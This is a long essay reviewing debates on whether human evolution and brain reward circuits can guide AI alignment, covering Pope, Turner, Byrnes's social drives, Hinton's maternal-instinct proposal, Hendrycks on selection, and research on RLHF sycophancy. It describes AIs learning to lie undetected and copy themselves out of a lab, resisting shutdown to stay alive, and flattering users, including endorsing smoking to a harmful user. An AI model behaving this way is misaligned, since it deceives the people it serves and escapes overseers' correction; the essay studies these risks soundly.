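Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI researchers, think learning within a lifetime is a better comparison with AI training than evolution is. Training changes the network that people will use, much as experience changes a brain, whereas evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then has to learn. *The evolution argument sucks* similarly argues that genes could hardly guarantee that every adult, whatever their upbringing, would want something as abstract as genetic fitness. Evolution's failure to do this is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail when they train a network directly.

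Some people predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often point out how quickly human abilities grew by evolutionary standards, but *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes that growth to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, death erases nearly everything an individual has learned. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. These assumptions are rough, but the gap is so large that moderate errors would not matter. Pope sees no comparable loss of learning in AI development, although he allows that AI progress could speed up suddenly for other reasons, such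 as AIs doing AI research.

Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in the ancestral environment and then released them into the modern one, because each generation learns afresh from its own surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two networks trained on different data than like one network that performs badly in a new environment.

This is a good objection to treating contraception as an example of a trained agent that changes its behaviour after training. But ancient and modern people learn with much the same reward function, which evolved in one environment and now operates in another. AI developers could face a similar problem if they chose a reward function and then trained a system in situations they had not foreseen. Unlike natural selection, they could notice this and change the reward function during training.

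Pope goes further and argues that once we understand why human abilities grew so fast and see that the cause does not apply to AI, we should not use evolution to forecast AI development. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other manufacturers have nothing to learn from it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the causes are never exactly the same. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* defends a more modest use of the analogy. The commenter argues that training a complicated system until it performs well does not show how it works, so its behaviour in new situations is hard to predict. Evolution is one illustration of this, but the argument does not depend on it.

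### How reward shapes what people want

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains how rewards lead to values. In his example, you go for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in your brain, which makes you more likely to have the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends", in similar situations. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so you mostly learn to want pizza and company. If you had gone because you expected the pizza to activate your reward circuits, you would have moved a little closer to wanting reward for its own sake.

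Turner also imagines a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button whenever it does. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. It can foresee that if it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. If it has come to care about getting the rubbish into the bin, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually refuse to wirehead for the same kind of reason.

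If this is right, a reward function helps cause a person's values but does not describe them. A teacher's praise may help a child come to love the piano, but it would be strange to judge the adult pianist's life by how much praise it contained. Using the evolved reward function as the standard for values, or as the target for an AI, seems like a similar mistake. Rewards could still be useful evidence of what someone has come to care about.

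Turner accepts several limits to the argument. It applies most clearly to learning methods that strengthen successful actions without predicting their consequences. An agent that plans by predicting its own reward might pursue reward directly, and AIXI, an idealised agent in AI theory, does so by definition. A robot that happened to press the button before it cared about anything else could also come to value pressing it, so Turner would keep the button out of reach early in training. Training on many different tasks is another risk, because thinking about reward might help with tasks that otherwise call for different thoughts, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

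The evidence from people is mixed. Turner believes most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Pleasure and reward can differ, but this choice suggests that many people care about something more internal than pizza. The argument also explains the behaviour of Olds's rats less well than it explains why people avoid a drug they have never tried, because the rats had already felt the current when they began pressing the lever.

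Pope draws hope from this stage because most people do not pursue reward above everything else. Human values are therefore an example of what AI safety researchers often worry about, which is a system learning goals that differ from its reward. Pope concludes that researchers could try to find out how to produce a good difference. A critic replied that an AI's goals could also come to differ from its reward, but nobody should expect them to match human values.

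Turner thinks the process is less fragile than that. Turner expects that you would mostly get along with a version of yourself who grew up finding spiders as rewarding as you find small furry animals, and small furry animals only as rewarding as you find spiders, and that the two of you could agree to keep some places for rabbits and others for spiders. But this difference in taste matters little to anyone else. Someone who grew up finding other people's distress rewarding would be much harder to live with.

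### What genes can attach rewards to

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner asks how evolution could make people care about something like family. Signals from the eyes reach the brain in a predictable place, so genes can connect a reward to them, and a built-in detector for cute faces is plausible. But children have to learn what a family is, and genes have no obvious way to specify in advance which brain cells will represent it. Turner infers that genes cannot directly make the brain release a reward whenever a person thinks about their family. AI developers have the same difficulty if they want a system to care about trees, because they cannot say before training which part of the network will represent a tree.

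The concept of a person may always form in roughly the same part of the brain, where genes could direct a circuit. Turner replies that people born blind develop a very different brain layout. If caring about others depended on a circuit that checked the usual place, they would lack an important cause of concern for others. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts below 4 per cent. He later raised this to about 8 per cent for several interesting kinds of thought, then lowered it to 3 per cent.

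The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that evolution had ways of regulating hunger, danger and reproduction long before complex brains existed. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict the body's states, so their concepts become linked to these older systems. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can trigger the chemistry of fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts in this way.

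Cannell thinks that genes locate learned concepts by using cues as rough substitutes for them. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large thing moving nearby, which is almost always a parent, and soon learns to recognise that parent. If it meets a human first, it may follow the human instead. Similarly, people tend not to be attracted to those they grew up with, which usually prevents incest but can fail when siblings grow up apart. Turner accepts that genes can use cues like these, but says that a chick responding to something it can see is not an example of genes locating an abstract concept.

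Much of this dispute is about what counts as specifying a value directly. All three accounts give a large role to learning guided by simpler signals that evolution supplied. Adoptive parents show how far the resulting values can be from promoting genetic fitness. A baby's face and cry affect them even though the baby does not share their genes, and they come to love that particular child. Few would think their love was a mistake if they learned why such responses evolved.

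Turner's argument also means that an AI with a copy of the human reward function might not acquire human values. It would have a different body and upbringing, so the same rewards might lead it to value other things.

### One species and many people

The world's roughly eight billion people are close to a single case of selection shaping rewards, because they inherited their reward circuits from the same ancestors. They provide many more cases of rewards shaping values, which is a good reason to study that stage. But all of them learned with human brains, and nearly all grew up among other humans. Comparing them therefore shows how much values can vary in creatures like us, but is much weaker evidence about a learner with a different design.

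Even so, people's values vary a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a bad sign for AI, because an engineer wants a process that gives the same result every time. They accept that some disagreements are about facts. For instance, once it was clear that leaded petrol damaged children's brains, politicians with very different outlooks could agree that they did not want this. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that knowledge would settle every disagreement, but they expect a large majority of people would choose to keep life on Earth from dying out. An AI could share that value even if people's other disagreements remained unresolved.

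Culture also makes it hard to tell which human traits evolution produced. In the 1960s, researchers showed people from 16 societies the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American students judged the lines to be equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. If upbringing can affect how long a line looks, a value that seems natural to everyone in one society may also depend heavily on upbringing.

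Yudkowsky and Soares warn that developers cannot simply raise an AI like a child, because human culture had its effects on human brains. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which no nonhuman species has done. We can't tell from the human case whether the models acquire values from that writing or only learn to describe them.

*The evolution argument sucks* recommends studying AI systems directly. The average death toll of past wars might be a reasonable estimate for the next war if you knew nothing else about it, but almost any information about that war would be more useful. Researchers can now observe how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, which they could not do when people first made the comparison with evolution. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about AIs far more capable than people, and evidence from today's systems may not apply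 to those either.

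## Proposals to give AI human-like social drives

Someone who doubts that human evolution can be used to predict how AIs will turn out may still look to it for ideas about how to build them. Humans are the only known general intelligences that sometimes care about others, including strangers who will never repay them. Some mechanism in people produces that concern, and an engineer who wants an AI to care about people could start by finding out how it works.

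Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and that if humans cannot, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

The argument depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. Human kindness develops in people who grow up slowly, in human bodies, among others of roughly equal strength. If people do bring about a good future, they will do it as many individuals who keep one another in check, and a single very powerful AI with the same drives would be in a different position. The argument also shows only that a design exists, not that it is the best one. Byrnes would find it "quite surprising" if the best plan turned out to imitate biology, and he treats human drives as a starting point.

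Byrnes is writing about a kind of AI that does not exist yet, which would learn by reinforcement throughout its life, as he thinks the brain does. In his scenario, a research group has built one that pursues its reward with no concern for people, and asks him what reward function to write instead. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to pause AI development have already failed. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, and offers his ideas as the least hopeless he can find.

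### Rewards that depend on thoughts

*Reward Function Design* explains why Byrnes expects that rewarding kind behaviour and penalising cruelty and deceit will fail to make an AI kind. A reward function that depends only on visible behaviour can penalise a lie only when someone detects it, so an undetected lie gets the same reward as honesty. He therefore expects the AI to learn not to get caught. It might begin by breaking a small rule unnoticed, find that it benefits from doing so, and eventually copy itself out of the laboratory.

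Byrnes contrasts this with how he would respond to an all-powerful being who offered him a series of secret deals. On the first day, he would press a button that put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevented 100,000 people from contracting HIV. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for his spouse, and he would refuse to press it, even though nobody would find out and the earlier deals had all paid off. He attributes the difference to his brain's reward function, which responds to his belief that the aliens would suffer.

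Human rewards often depend on thoughts. Someone who realises an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased, though nothing around them has changed. Byrnes wants a field of research into which reward functions would make an AI care about people's welfare for its own sake. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that almost nobody in brain-inspired AI studies the reward function itself, because most researchers study how the brain learns from it.

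### How innate circuits could recognise a thought

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, acquires its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including those that produce innate rewards.

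It is difficult to connect the steering subsystem to learned thoughts. If Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, your brain represents the news as a pattern of activity whose meaning depends on what you have learned. The steering subsystem cannot interpret that pattern, yet you feel a thrill. Turner doubts that genes can attach rewards to such thoughts at all, but Byrnes thinks they can do so indirectly.

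In fear of spiders, a crude detector in the brainstem responds to skittering shapes by setting off a jittery feeling and drawing attention to the spider. Other circuits learn which thoughts accompany this reaction and can then trigger it themselves. That is why people jump when they hear that there is a spider behind them, even though the detector has detected nothing.

Byrnes's explanation of sympathy uses the same parts. Suppose Maya sees her friend Tom burn his hand:

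1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving switch on a signal that Maya is thinking of a person. Learned associations can also switch it on, so Tom need not be in the room.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns Maya's attention away from the state of her own body. Her cortex is now modelling Tom, so any feeling it represents is the one she takes him to have.
3. From her own injuries, Maya's brain has learned to recognise the activity in the cortex that goes with pain. It recognises that activity now.
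4. The steering subsystem receives the signals for "person" and "pain" together and treats them as another person's pain. Because Tom is a friend, Maya gets a negative reward.

Maya's brain must also stop learning for a moment, or the effect would wear off. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes disputes Beren Millidge's view that empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn what is rewarding. Similar things may evoke similar feelings at first, but people easily learn to feel differently about them, as with tofu and feta. Maya's hand does not hurt when Tom burns his, so if her brain kept learning, it would soon learn that other people's burns do not hurt her. Byrnes therefore proposes that the circuit for recognising pain learns only while Maya attends to her own body.

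If he is right, an AI that becomes very good at predicting people's feelings will not come to share them unless its designers add something similar. His argument also raises a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who guess that kindness began because human brains did not fully separate other people's feelings from their own. They would need to explain why brains never learned to do so.

### Four social rewards

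*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the rewards from this circuit by whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

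Byrnes thinks one circuit produces both Sympathy and Approval, though they seem like different motives. The circuit responds strongly when someone looks you in the eye or calls your name, and the person is usually thinking about you at those moments. If their pleasure is rewarding then, you learn to want them to feel pleased with you. Someone who hardly notices a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would come to care more about admiration than about other people's happiness.

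People can also get a faint version of Approval Reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans may feel good wearing a pair even when alone. Byrnes calls this feeling pride, suspects that many people seek it thousands of times a day, and thinks that much of morality depends on it.

### How well neuroscience supports the account

The division into two subsystems has the best evidence. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of cell types in the mouse brain. The cortex, striatum and hippocampus contain many cells of largely the same types, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more specialised types. One would expect this pattern if learning relies on a general method that works better with more cells, while each innate reaction needs its own circuit. Even swallowing requires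 a circuit that moves dozens of muscles in order and coordinates them with breathing.

Chen and Macosko also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents caused thirst, itching or nausea. Stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. But Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing, so their support for it is not independent. The atlases show that the steering regions could hold many specialised circuits, but they do not show whether those circuits produce the four rewards in his table.

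Experiments on rats are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it. Byrnes points out that they might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which would not require them to model its feelings. He found no evidence on whether rats make an effort to harm rats they dislike.

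Byrnes is sure of the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the learned triggers. He is fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, but calls his circuits for particular drives speculative and oversimplified. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, he says the cells that would register friend or enemy are "not yet known to science". He guesses that they are two small groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do.

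A reader in the same discussion doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish those who break social norms. The reader argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could begin with ordinary conflict. For example, Alice wants pizza and gets angry when her sister Beth demands sushi instead. Everyone learns from such cases that anger at a person shows dislike of what that person is doing, and they can then display their values by getting angry at the right people. This is plausible, but Byrnes could answer the objection easily, which shows how little constrains the theory until someone finds the circuits.

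### What Byrnes would keep

In notes from 2026, Byrnes proposes keeping something like Sympathy and Approval in an AI and leaving out Schadenfreude and Provocation. A designer could do this by permanently setting the AI to treat everyone as a friend. The AI could still stand up to bullies, because it would sympathise with their victims and could plan accordingly. Byrnes also sees no use for loneliness, lust or the wish to make others afraid.

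Leaving some human drives out of an AI may have side effects. Byrnes theorises that people recognise feelings in others by using what they learned from having those feelings themselves, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to notice it in others. He suggests that designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find some other way for the AI to recognise it.

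He insists that sympathy alone would not be enough. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. With enough power, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with "hedonium", an imagined material that does nothing but feel pleasure. Nozick's experience machine would be a mild version of this future. According to *Social drives 1*, sympathy also pushes people in this direction, for instance towards secretly medicating an unhappy friend, and it helped motivate lobotomies. Approval usually pushes harder the other way, because people take pride in respecting one another's wishes.

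An AI would therefore need both rewards, in proportions that nobody knows. Byrnes reasons that very strong sympathy would lead the AI to maximise bliss and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between should work. He admits that this argument is not conclusive. The workable range might be narrow, and it might move as the AI gained abilities, since a wish for people to be happy is less dangerous in an AI that can only offer advice. He also considers an AI that respects social norms but gradually shifts them until people approve of hedonium. He hopes that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove.

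### Whom the AI would care about

An AI's sympathy also has to extend to the right beings. The detectors that trigger human sympathy respond reliably to family members and never to bacteria, and people disagree about flies. An AI that sympathized with too few kinds of beings might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, while one that sympathized with too many might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

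An AI given human-like sympathy might also be motivated to avoid feeling it. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and looking away relieves the unpleasantness just as helping does. *Social drives 1* describes other ways people escape it. They can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and he attributes this partly to their pride in being compassionate. An AI with sympathy but no such pride might learn to ignore the people it was supposed to help.

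Byrnes is inclined to tune an AI to care about people, and to let it treat animals well to the extent that people want this. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters regardless of what people want would set the detectors differently, and no discovery about the hypothalamus could settle who is right.

### Whether kindness needs a balance of power

Another worry is that the desire for approval keeps people honest only because others might catch them. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI much smarter than people could think of lies that nobody would discover. If it wanted only admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

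Byrnes counters that people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. He also finds that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. He infers that his honesty comes mainly from pride in being honest and correct. But people with unchecked power over others often behave worse, and pride may fade in someone who never faces real disapproval. He concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

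Byrnes describes two ways a person might come to take pride in knowing about wine. One man learns about it because the people he admires are wine lovers. Another loves the taste, comes to admire people who share his enthusiasm, and so takes pride in being like them. For an AI, Byrnes distrusts the first route, which begins with other people's approval. An AI that wants the approval of a supervisor called Hugh gets its reward whenever Hugh is pleased, even if it was dishonest, so it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

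Byrnes would rather start by giving an AI a dislike of being confused. Such an AI might come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and recognises that this sounds like him. He would ask the AI how to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. This is currently his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail, perhaps because people would ignore the AI's advice.

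### Mothers and babies

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he does not want people to rely on dominating it. He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He argued that most AIs with this instinct would keep it because they would not want people to die.

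Hinton repeated the proposal that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. In September 2026 he made a more general version of the point, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said that people might be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were their well-being, but that the main concern of current systems is to achieve whatever goal someone gives them.

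Mothers and babies may not be the only model of a less capable party influencing a more capable one. Miller's comparison between genes and brains is another, and shareholders have some control over managers who understand the business far better than they do. The maternal model also might not transfer to machines. A baby's cry influences its mother because selection adapted each of them to the other over millions of years, and because caring for her own offspring spread her genes. Maternal care also has limits, as the history of infanticide shows.

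A baby has little control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on machine vision, called Hinton's approach "the wrong way to frame it". TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton could reply that good mothers want their children to become independent. But people might never catch up with an AI the way children eventually catch up with their mothers.

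According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The site adds that a machine that only simulates caring may stop when its incentives change, and that critics regard the maternal instinct as partly a cultural myth. If Byrnes's theory is correct, a program could reproduce what the relevant circuits do without their chemistry, and for safety, the reliability of the resulting behaviour matters most. But Hinton has not proposed a circuit, and TMTPost reports that he admits the technical details are unclear.

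*Mammalian Value Systems*, a 2016 paper by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic at separation, and play. Sarma and Hay suggest that human values combine this mammalian inheritance with human thought and thousands of years of culture. An AI learning what people value could start with the inheritance as a rough guess at those values and refine it.

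This treats evolved drives more as a target than as a template. Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron later urged researchers to replicate the key findings about human motivation before anyone builds an AI on them. That would also be wise when using evolved drives as a template.

### The case against copying

Panksepp's list includes rage and fear as well as care. Human drives evolved together, and many of them helped our ancestors compete with one another for food, mates and rank. An AI has no such history, so copying the whole set would give it aggression, status-seeking and a fear of death that it might otherwise lack. Some researchers would still add something similar on purpose. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that a group at the University of Southern California is considering whether AIs need a sense of their own vulnerability.

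Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs may acquire selfish motives even if nobody copies them from humans. He points out that selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. AI development could easily supply all three, because companies make many versions of a system, build new ones from old ones and keep whatever competes best. If an AI that bends rules earns more money, firms that use it will outgrow their rivals. Hendrycks also warns that some causes of human altruism could work against people. Kinship might lead AIs to favour other AIs, and reciprocity gives them little reason to help people who have nothing to offer in return.

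Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They argue that selection produces selfish creatures when it is blind, and that the more that intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles natural selection. Just as dog breeders chose docile, obedient animals, developers and customers can favour AIs that do what people ask, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no general reason to project the motives of wild animals onto AI. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

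The comparison with dogs works best for traits that people can see, such as biting, which a breeder soon notices. A developer may not find out which AIs lie. If customers keep whichever assistant finishes the most tasks, they may unknowingly select for AIs that break rules, as in Brennan and colleagues' model. That supports Hendrycks, although it depends on how well people can inspect the systems they choose between. Even if designers gave an AI a well-chosen form of sympathy, selection might remove it if less sympathetic AIs were more profitable.

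Hinton expects an AI to try to stay alive because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. His worry does not depend on selection of either kind, and leaving out the human fear of death would not remove this reason to survive. Adding that fear would still be a mistake, because an AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would resist even when its task required it to shut down.

### Choosing which drives to copy

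Byrnes and Hinton both want to copy some human drives into AI and leave out others. They need a standard other than evolution for choosing which to copy, because compassion and spite presumably both evolved by helping our ancestors leave descendants.

Byrnes's notes give three practical requirements for an AI's motives. Programmers must know how to produce them, the motives must help protect the world from dangerous AIs within months, and people must be willing to go along with the plan. These requirements rule out many options, but Byrnes objects to hedonium for a different reason. He wants people who like ordinary lives to keep them, people who want to transform themselves to be free to do so, and the future to contain friendship, adventure and variety. He thinks the vast majority of people would agree.

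This is an appeal to what people value. Sympathy and pride presumably helped to form those values, so using them to judge human drives is to some extent circular. A constructivist can accept this, but a moral realist would also want to know whether the values most people share are correct.

Choosing which human drives to copy is also hard because people judge traits, whereas a designer has to choose rewards, and one reward can produce several traits. Byrnes does not want an AI that seeks status. But on his theory, the wish for status comes largely from Approval Reward, which also produces pride in honesty and keeps sympathy from turning into an effort to make everyone blissful. Removing the reward would remove all three effects. Whether an AI could develop the pride without the wish for status would depend on its training and on which people it admired. A drive's reputation among humans is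 therefore weak evidence about whether to copy it, and designers would have to test its effects in the AI.

They would also have to decide how far the resulting values may change. If they permanently fix some values, such as opposition to torture, they prevent the AI from correcting their moral mistakes, and the fixed values may stop making sense as the world changes. If they fix nothing, they cannot predict what the AI will eventually want. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards fixing little, because human societies already live with values that drift. He would trust the AI to look ahead and protect the values it cares about, so its initial drives would influence which later changes it allowed.

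## How AI systems are rewarded now, and with what results

Developers already reward AI systems for pleasing people, although nobody has built one with the social drives that Byrnes describes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned partly from human ratings of their answers, so their behaviour is evidence of what happens when human reactions become part of an AI's objective.

### Training on human approval

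A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) divides into two steps. First, crowdworkers compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices how to score any piece of text. Second, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

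Lambert and colleagues note that the mathematics of reinforcement learning came from control engineering, where success usually has a clear definition, such as using as little energy as possible. There is no such definition for satisfying human preferences. Preferences change over time, and a reward model reduces those of many people to one number. Developers then assume that a higher number means better behaviour.

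An evolved reward can enter an AI's objective unintentionally when a reward model is trained on human ratings. If people innately enjoy agreement and praise, raters will sometimes choose the more agreeable answer over the better one, and the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. This reward depends only on what the AI writes, unlike Byrnes's Approval Reward, which would depend on what an AI believed someone thought of it.

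AI researchers call the resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. A standard reward model assumes that

chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose a user is wrongly convinced that a business plan is sound, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that points out the flaw 60 per cent of the time. To fit these choices, the reward model has to score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then favours high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

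original probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. If the model originally agreed 30 per cent of the time and β is 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the trained model agrees 76 per cent of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to about 5 per cent. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model, in either direction.

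Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful where it favoured correction.

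Raters may choose agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions. As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the business example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30 per cent. But this requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model in training might learn to exploit that program's errors.

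*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers cannot express everything a rater cares about but does convey simple features such as agreement. It recommends training on prohibitions instead. The argument seems too strong, since the reward models in Shapira's tests favoured correction on most questions. Evidently, comparisons can also convey a preference for the truth, at least when the rater knows the truth.

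### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

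The same human reaction also undermined OpenAI's checks before the release, because asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery if they enjoy it. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

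The episode does not show how much the buttons contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

### What flattery does to people

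*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

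In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of chat. Half, chosen at random, talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Afterwards, everyone answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. In two other experiments, a total of 1,605 people read a single reply to a forum post while imagining that they had written the post.

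| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Own conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +25% | +62% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% | −28% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a sycophantic reply, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Telling people that the reply came from a human rather than an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. Many participants described the sycophantic AI as fair or objective.

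However, the comparison was between approval and disapproval. In the live chat, one version of the AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody could check who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chat, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm in this respect, because outsiders had already judged the writer to be in the wrong.

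Even with these limits, the results count against using people's immediate reactions as a target for AI. The participants preferred the AI that made them less likely to repair a relationship, though many of them presumably cared about it. A developer who trained on their ratings would get more of the same behaviour. Participants might give quite different ratings a month later, after they had or had not made up with their friend.

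### Learning whom to please

A model may also learn to flatter only the people who reward it for doing so. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small and medium-sized language models with simulated users. Another language model played the users and predicted how satisfied each would be with an answer. Half the users wanted approval for something harmful, and the rest were open to better advice.

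In one example, a 23-year-old who hoped to be a fashion model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin. After training, the AI replied that she would "be a fool not to try" if she thought it would give her an edge. When a tired new parent who was worried about second-hand smoke asked about smoking to relieve stress, the same AI suggested talking to a doctor and finding other ways to relax. The training did not require the AI to treat the two users differently, because a kind and well-phrased refusal could also have satisfied the first.

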